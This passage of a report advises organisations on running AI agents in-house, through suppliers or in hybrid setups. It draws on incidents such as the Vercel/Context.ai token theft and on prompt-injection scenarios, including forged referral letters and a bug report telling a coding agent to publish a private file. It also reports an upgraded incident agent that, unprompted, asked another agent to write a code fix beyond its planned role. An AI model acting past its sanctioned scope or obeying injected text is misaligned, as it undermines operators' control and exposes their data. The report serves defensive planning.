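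OpenAI could have stopped the leak by limiting which addresses the agent could open and what it could put in them. The customer's only strong control was to leave the mailbox disconnected or connect one with little in it. The retailer could ask the support agent's supplier to turn off web access or allow only the courier's tracking site. If the supplier can't do either, a good firewall at the retailer's office won't help.

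### Vercel and a supplier it never chose

In April 2026, an attacker reached some customers' secrets at Vercel, a company that runs websites and applications for other businesses. Vercel (2026) confirmed in its security bulletin that the attack began at Context.ai, which offered an AI tool for making documents and presentations. The two companies' accounts together give this sequence:

1. In March, an intruder got into Context.ai's cloud environment and probably took OAuth tokens that belonged to users of its consumer product.
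2. One of the tokens gave access to a Vercel employee's Google account for work.
3. From there, the attacker took over the employee's Vercel account and moved into the company's internal systems.
4. The attacker read customers' environment variables, which are settings that may contain passwords and keys. Those that customers had marked as "sensitive" were not among the ones Vercel reported as exposed.

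Vercel doesn't give an exact number of affected customers. It first found a "limited subset" and later a small number of additional accounts. It closed the incident in October.

Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted the tool "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google settings apparently allowed. There was probably no purchase for Vercel's security team to review. Even thorough vetting would have missed this, but Vercel could have caught it with a rule that blocks unapproved apps from company accounts. Vercel's customers could have limited the damage by marking their secrets as sensitive, but most had probably never heard of Context.ai.

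In March, Context.ai hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate the break-in and informed one customer, but it learned about the stolen tokens only in April, partly from Vercel. So a supplier that promises to report breaches promptly can report only what it has noticed. Context.ai also says the break-in did not affect its business product, which runs on customers' own systems. That would make sense if customers hold their own credentials, but the claim is the company's own and concerns a separate product.

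The retailer can't vet every app that the help desk supplier's staff might connect to their accounts. But it can ask whether the supplier blocks unapproved apps, and it can avoid letting the supplier store a key that would be dangerous if someone else got it.

### What a supplier can do better

The Drift case also shows why companies buy services rather than run everything themselves. Salesloft replaced the keys it managed centrally, which disabled all the affected OAuth tokens at once. Customers that had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys had to cancel those keys one by one. OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak protected every Deep Research user, including those who never heard about the flaw.

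A large supplier can also compare attacks across its customers, so it may notice one that a single customer might miss. Even Okta, which sells security products, found the attempts in its own logs only after it learned of the Drift theft. But a large supplier's agents aren't necessarily secure, as leading AI laboratories failed to contain some of their own agents in 2026.

The same concentration makes a supplier worth attacking. An intruder at Drift got credentials for hundreds of companies, whereas breaking into the retailer's server would yield only one company's. The retailer's server may still be easier to break into, though it is less likely to attract a skilled attacker. Nobody has published figures showing which risk is greater for a company of this size.

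### Which rules are binding?

Authorities have written a good deal about suppliers and, more recently, about agents. Some of it is law and some is only advice:

| Document | Status | What it asks of the organisation that uses a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the data protection law of the EU, with a UK version | Binding on nearly every business that handles personal data there | Choose a supplier with sufficient guarantees, sign a contract with set terms and control its subcontractors |
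| DORA, an EU regulation on digital resilience | Binding on banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU | Keep a register of technology contracts, and secure audit and exit rights for important services |
| US bank regulators' guidance on third parties, from 2023 | Advice, though bank examiners refer to it | Manage each supplier from planning to termination, in proportion to the risk |
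| Five Eyes guidance on agents, from 2026 | Advice | Limit what agents can do, verify their components and assign responsibility |
| NIST AI 800-5, from 2026 | A summary of other people's opinions | Nothing |

The GDPR applies to the retailer because its customers' emails contain personal data. Under it, the retailer is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the supplier is a processor, which acts on the retailer's instructions. Article 28 requires a contract under which the supplier keeps the data secure, allows audits, and deletes or returns the data when the service ends. The supplier needs the retailer's authorisation to use subprocessors. If that authorisation is general, the supplier has to tell the retailer about each new subprocessor so that the retailer can object.

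This duty requires the supplier to give notice if it sends emails to a new model company, but Article 28 doesn't specifically require notice if the supplier switches to a different model from the same company. The retailer has to add that requirement to the contract.

After a breach, the supplier has to tell the retailer without undue delay. A British retailer then normally has 72 hours to report the breach to the regulator, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Customers can claim compensation from the retailer, which may be able to recover part of it from the supplier. The retailer remains responsible throughout for choosing a suitable supplier and protecting the data.

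DORA, which has applied since January 2025, covers banks but not ordinary retailers. A bank that bought the same support agent would remain fully responsible for meeting its legal duties, whatever the supplier did. If the agent supported a critical or important function, the contract would also have to give the bank and its supervisors the right to inspect the supplier, and the bank would need a plan for ending the arrangement. The US guidance assigns responsibility the same way, but it isn't legally binding. The retailer could include DORA's inspection and exit terms in its own contract if the supplier agrees.

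Cloudflare took a similar view after it lost data through Drift. It found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all, though it had seen no suspicious use of them. Although the break-in happened at Salesloft, Cloudflare apologised to customers and told them it was responsible for its choice of tools.

### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners pay particular attention to third-party components. An attacker can publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a real one, and an agent that loads new packages while it runs may pick up code nobody has checked. The agencies recommend keeping a register of trusted components, allowing only approved versions of approved tools, and checking those versions regularly. They also point buyers to guidance on software bills of materials, which list the components in a product. Such a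 list would help the retailer check whether a flaw like the one in Langflow affects its supplier, but it doesn't describe how the model behaves.

In one of their examples, which is close to the support agent, an organisation's agent sorts support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on old permission decisions instead of checking each request. Because the agents are poorly separated, the attacker can then move on to those that handle billing and refunds. The example is invented, but the retailer can ask about each step. For instance, if the supplier checks permissions only when a session starts, a later refund may go through on a decision that is hours out of date.

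The agencies warn that it can be hard to tell which part of a system caused an error when there are several agents and the logs are scattered. They want organisations to decide in advance who owns the risk and who answers for mistakes. For the retailer, that means naming an employee who is responsible for the bought agent, even though the retailer wrote none of its code. The agencies also say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when a person has to approve an action.

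The guidance is advisory and states that it isn't legal advice. Some of it is hard for a small buyer to follow. For example, an appendix says to use only components that the owner fully understands, which would rule out almost any commercial model if taken literally.

So far, NIST has mostly collected views on agent security. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public comment in the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarised the responses in NIST AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. They found wide agreement that agents bring new threats, that worries about these threats hold back adoption, and that established security practices still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to offer practical guidance,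 help organisations share information and promote standards.

Many respondents to NIST's request for information would rather extend the existing frameworks than have a new one. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) calls this the most common position and lists Amazon and Microsoft among its supporters. Both companies sell agent services and already work with these frameworks, so they would benefit from keeping them. Buyers might benefit too, because agent questions added to a familiar audit would probably reach more suppliers than a separate certificate that few have.

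Until such standards exist, the Five Eyes agencies advise using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and expanding their access in stages. Letting a new agent read 200,000 customer records and issue refunds would hardly follow that advice. The retailer could start the bought agent on questions about opening hours and delivery times, with no access to customer records. It could then let the agent look up one record per ticket and draft replies for staff. It could allow small refunds only after several months of test emails, log comparisons and at least one drill in which someone cancels the agent's access.

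## How should an organisation choose for a particular agent?

The retailer may find that some of these early jobs don't need an agent. Its website can list opening hours, and a courier's tracking page can give delivery times. Even a refund for a damaged kettle could go through a web form where the customer picks her order, ticks "damaged" and uploads a photograph. Ordinary code would apply the same refund rule as the gateway. An attacker could still lie on the form, but there would be no agent for him to hijack.

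### When is it better not to deploy?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider reducing or dropping a low-value process before giving it to an agent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre adds, in a post reprinted by New Business, that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. Taken literally, the requirement to understand an agent's actions would exclude every agent, because nobody can fully explain why a language model chose a particular step. Containment is the more practical test, because the retailer can check it by placing a test order.

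The NCSC researcher David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a system may not be a good use for a language model if it cannot tolerate the risk left after all safeguards. He also repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing.

The support agent's lookups already follow this rule if each ticket's token covers only the sender's own record. Refunds are harder, since a customer can ask for one but cannot issue it. If the retailer would let any customer claim a particular refund with a button on its website, the agent adds little risk, and the button alone might be enough. Otherwise, a member of staff should approve the refund.

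Not deploying an agent also has drawbacks. At the earlier estimate of £1 per email, answering everything by hand costs the retailer £10,000 a month. Refusing outright may also lead employees to connect agents without telling anyone, so a refusal works better when the organisation offers an alternative such as the web form.

### Anthropic's four questions

*Zero risk isn't the job*, a July 2026 guide for security chiefs by Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, assesses an agent with four questions:

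1. What untrusted content does it take in?
2. What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
3. What is its blast radius if it is misaligned, meaning that it does something its owner didn't intend?
4. What can the company observe?

Clinton applies them to an agent that helps Anthropic's engineers when a service fails. It can read production logs, post in Slack and draft a report. He found no untrusted content, because the logs and messages were Anthropic's own. The agent could write only messages and new documents, and the worst outcome his team could think of was that some mildly sensitive log lines would appear in a restricted channel. Every action was logged in the company's security monitoring system, so Anthropic approved the agent.

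In November 2025, Anthropic moved this agent from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before the responsible engineer arrived. It then used Slack to ask another agent with access to the code to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, so no harm followed. Clinton concludes that companies should restrict what an agent can access and do, rather than rely on the limits of today's model.

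That is a good lesson, but it conflicts with his claim that an agent with no untrusted content has almost no agent-specific risk. Nobody attacked this agent, yet it found a route its owners had not planned. The answer "none" is also debatable, because a public service's logs often contain text from outsiders, such as the web addresses they request.

None of the four questions is about who runs the agent. The retailer would answer the first two the same way for its own harness and for a supplier's. The third covers an agent that goes wrong, but not a thief who steals the platform's stored tokens, as happened at Drift. The fourth comes closest, because a supplier decides which records its customers can get. For a company that has already decided to buy, Clinton provides a helpful list of controls that it should ask vendors to demonstrate, including an off switch and a network filter that the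 agent cannot reconfigure.

### A scheme from a body that sells no agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, separates the impact of a failure from its likelihood. Impact depends on how much error the task tolerates, what sensitive data and outside systems the agent can reach, what it can change, and whether those changes are reversible. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, and exposure to outside content.

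IMDA also counts "agent being provided or operated by an external party" as a factor in likelihood, because the customer may see and control less. But it compares a supplier's agent that offers limited transparency with an internal one that offers full visibility, and doesn't account for an internal team that misses an urgent fix over a weekend. It also treats the agent as one object with one operator, so it doesn't help the retailer decide whether to keep the payment key and rent the harness.

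IMDA's framework includes an example from Dayos, a company that sells an agent platform and uses it for its own IT help desk. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put requests into three tiers:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with audits every two weeks |
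| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, new software in production | Nothing |

The third tier is useful because it makes "no agent" a normal result. The first tier is less convincing because Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible. If an impostor persuades the agent to reset an employee's password, locking the account afterwards doesn't recover any files the impostor has copied. A company that uses this scheme should ask whether it can undo the consequences of an action as well as the action itself.

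The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 deals more directly with placement. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency recommends separating the agent's execution, its supporting infrastructure and the model service where possible. The agency also says organisations should be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model. The article doesn't say which of these parts the organisation should run itself. To decide that, an organisation has to work out for each part who could read the text, use the keys and stop the agent under each arrangement.

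### How much safer would in-house have to be?

Suppose a larger company compares two ways of running one agent. All the figures are invented, and the company uses this formula:

yearly cost = running cost + chance of hijack × loss from hijack + chance of platform breach × loss from breach

A platform breach is a break-in at whoever runs the agent's platform, which is the company itself if the agent is in-house.

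| | In-house | Platform-managed |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | €300,000 | €100,000 |
| Hijack | 20% × €100,000 = €20,000 | 20% × €150,000 = €30,000 |
| Total before breaches | €320,000 | €130,000 |

Excluding breach losses, running the agent in-house costs €190,000 more a year than using the supplier. If a breach would cost €10 million, running it in-house saves money only if it cuts the yearly chance of a breach by more than 1.9 percentage points, for example from 3% to below 1.1%. If the yearly chance with the supplier is 1%, even perfect in-house security would not cover the extra cost. The cut must exceed 0.19 points if a breach would cost €100 million, and 38 points if it would cost €500,000.

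The company is unlikely to know either chance this precisely. A supplier with a 10% yearly chance of a breach would get through five years without one 59% of the time, and a supplier with a 1% chance would do so 95% of the time, so five clean years are weak evidence about a difference of 1.9 percentage points. The company knows even less about its own new platform, which has no history.

Some of the other inputs matter more than others:

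| Change to the example | Extra cost of in-house before breaches | Cut in breach chance needed at a €10 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | €190,000 | 1.9 points |
| Chance of hijack is 2%, not 20% | €199,000 | 1.99 points |
| Hijack on the platform costs €1 million, not €150,000 | €20,000 | 0.2 points |
| Three agents share €240,000 of the in-house running cost | €30,000 | 0.3 points |

The chance of a hijack, which benchmarks are mainly designed to measure, barely affects this choice because it is the same for both options. The size of the loss matters much more, but the company can often reduce it without moving the agent, for instance by setting a limit in its own payment system. It should find out what that limit would cost before pricing a new platform.

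A hybrid agent can also reduce the loss from a breach at the supplier. If the company's tools return so few details that a breach would cost €1 million instead of €10 million, and the chance of a breach is 2% a year, the company saves an average of €180,000 a year.

Average losses are a poor guide for a company that a single loss could bankrupt. A 1% annual chance of losing €10 million costs €100,000 a year on average, which looks affordable, but the loss itself would bankrupt a company with €5 million in reserve. That company may reasonably pay more than the formula justifies to avoid the risk, or refuse to give any supplier enough data to cause such a loss. The formula also doesn't work for harms that have no sensible price, such as a patient's death.

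### Can one policy cover every agent?

A company could avoid these calculations by treating all its agents alike. "Always in-house" appeals to security teams because nobody outside can change the harness or hold the keys. But it fails companies that cannot staff it. Richie Adetimehin, a consultant whom Senior Executive quotes, says that owning a control plane brings "operational responsibility that vendors would absorb". If nobody at the company can install an urgent fix on a Saturday, a good supplier is probably safer. The company could hire a contractor to run everything, but then it would have to vet the contractor. In the same article, Mani suggests a compromise: "Own the trust boundary and the evals. Rent the rest." (Evals are the tests that show whether an agent does its job.)

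"Always vet" suits small companies, and may be all they need for an agent that can do little harm. It fails when the harm can't be undone, because a supplier's tests can only show that a bad action is unlikely, and its contract may only provide for compensation afterwards. The company then needs its own check to stop a bad action before it takes effect.

Choosing a hybrid for every agent would let the company keep its tools and keys while the supplier maintains the agent loop, but tool results would still go to the supplier. The company can shorten a customer's record before sending it, but it can remove little from a free-text letter that the agent has to read in full. A hybrid agent also needs someone to maintain the company's half, which is wasted effort if the agent only reads public information.

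### Four agents, four answers

The following decisions apply to four invented organisations:

| | Travel agency's question answerer | Retailer's support agent | Software company's coding agent | Hospital's referral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Platform-managed | Hybrid | Platform-managed, on throwaway machines | Enterprise-managed, drafts only |
| Parts kept inside | Only the settings and the administrator's login | Tools, credentials, gateway, payment limit | Production keys and the right to accept changes | Everything, except possibly the model |
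| Scopes | Read pages on listed sites | One customer's record, one refund up to £50, one reply | Read two codebases, propose changes to them | Read one letter and one patient's record, add a draft |
| Logs | Questions, pages read, spending | Gateway, database and payments, plus copies of the supplier's sessions | Commands, files read, network connections | Letter, draft, clinician's changes and approval |
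| Human approval | New sites or connections | Larger refunds, replies outside the templates | Every code change and public reply | Every entry in a patient's record |

#### A small firm that reads public pages

A travel agency with eight employees wants an agent that answers staff questions about visa rules and museum opening times from public websites. Someone could tamper with one of those sites, so the pages are untrusted input. But the agent has no customer data or mailbox and can't book anything. The worst likely result is a wrong answer, so employees should open the linked page before telling a customer she doesn't need a visa.

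The agency has nobody to maintain a server, and an in-house harness would protect almost nothing. The agency's work here is mostly choosing settings. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, for example, describes controls over who can use an agent, which apps it connects to, what it may write and how much it spends. The agency should leave every app disconnected. It should also turn off memory between sessions, because a false claim from one page could otherwise affect later answers.

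Connecting the agent to customers' bookings would reverse this decision. A malicious page could then make the agent put passport details into a web request. The agency would have to give the booking work to a separate agent that can't open web pages, or keep doing it by hand.

#### The support agent

The retailer should use a hybrid agent. The two worst harms are false refunds and leaked customer records, and the retailer can limit both on its own systems, no matter who runs the harness. Moving the harness in-house would mainly change who reads the emails. For a single agent, that doesn't justify building a full control plane, so the payment limit and the small service that holds the payment key are enough to start with.

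The supplier would still hold 120,000 conversations after a year if nobody deleted any. If the retailer copies each session to its own log and deletes the supplier's version after 60 days, the supplier holds about 20,000 at a time. The lookup tool should return only the fields that a reply needs.

Clinton recommends that, by default, an agent that takes in untrusted content should only draft emails, which a person then checks before they go out. At a minute per email, checking would take the retailer's staff about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. The retailer can avoid most of this work by letting the agent send replies from fixed templates to the address that opened the ticket, and having staff check everything else.

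If the retailer could not let an outsider read the emails, as might be true of a pharmacy, it would instead need an in-house harness and an open-weight model. A retailer that can't maintain even the small payment service should buy a platform-managed agent and leave all refunds to staff.

#### A coding agent that reads public bug reports

A software company publishes one program's code and keeps another's private. The two programs share components, so the company's agent needs access to both codebases to fix bugs. Anyone can file a bug report, so an attacker could file one claiming that the agent must post a private configuration file in the public discussion to reproduce the error.

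Buying this agent as a service is reasonable if a supplier already hosts the private code. McKerchar recommends cloud environments over sandboxes on a developer's own machine because they isolate the agent better and need less configuration. A hijacked agent on a developer's laptop might find her passwords, but the supplier's machine holds only what the company put there, and the supplier deletes it when the task ends. However, the company usually can't run its own security software on the supplier's machines, as with Cowork's cloud sessions.

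Anthropic works in a similar way. According to Clinton, an internal agent writes more than half of the code that staff and agents submit for review. The agent runs on temporary machines without access to production keys, and a person reviews each change before the company accepts it. This shows the arrangement can work at scale, but Clinton doesn't report how many bad changes the reviewers missed.

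The throwaway machine should be able to connect only to listed addresses. Clinton calls such a list the strongest control against prompt injection because it stops stolen data from reaching an attacker, but data can still leak through a listed site that accepts uploads from anyone, as many code-sharing sites do. The company should therefore allow downloads from such sites but block uploads, and have an employee approve every public reply. Changes to the scripts that build and test the program need review before anyone runs them, because those scripts may run on machines that hold keys.

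If the private code were something too valuable for any supplier to see, such as a bank's trading program, the company should run the whole agent itself, including the model. If it turns out that most bugs can be handled with only the public code, it is cheaper to keep the private code away from the agent and let developers handle the rest.

#### A hospital agent that writes to patient records

A hospital receives referral letters from outside clinics and wants an agent to copy diagnoses, medicines and allergies into its patient records. A forged letter could contain hidden instructions, and the agent could also miscopy a genuine one, for example by turning 5 mg into 50 mg. The hospital can restore an earlier version of the record, but by then a patient may have been treated on the basis of the wrong one.

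The hospital should not deploy the agent as proposed. It could deploy one that reads a letter and writes a draft in a separate queue, with no credential for changing the record. Ordinary code would match the letter to a patient by name, date of birth and hospital number. A clinician would see the draft beside the original passage, correct it and approve it. The hospital's own software would add the entry only after that approval.

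The harness, credentials and logs should stay inside, because the letters are highly sensitive and the hospital has to be able to stop the agent immediately. The hospital can use a supplier's model if the contract and the law allow the supplier to process health data. Otherwise it needs an open-weight model. This assumes the hospital has an IT department that can run such a system around the clock, as many do.

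Suppose 200 letters arrive each day, and checking a draft takes two minutes while typing an entry by hand takes six. Checking takes almost seven hours a day, but the agent still saves more than 13. That saving depends on careful checks, and a clinician who approves a draft in five seconds has probably not read the letter. IMDA suggests monitoring how often people overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. The hospital could also insert a few drafts with known mistakes and count how many its staff catch, as long as its software blocks those drafts from reaching a real record.

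The agent could act without approval if its job were only to sort letters by department and a second check caught any it misplaced. A mistake would then cause a short delay. But if clinicians don't have two minutes for each letter, the hospital should not use the agent and should instead ask the clinics that refer the most patients to use an electronic form with separate fields for medicines and allergies.
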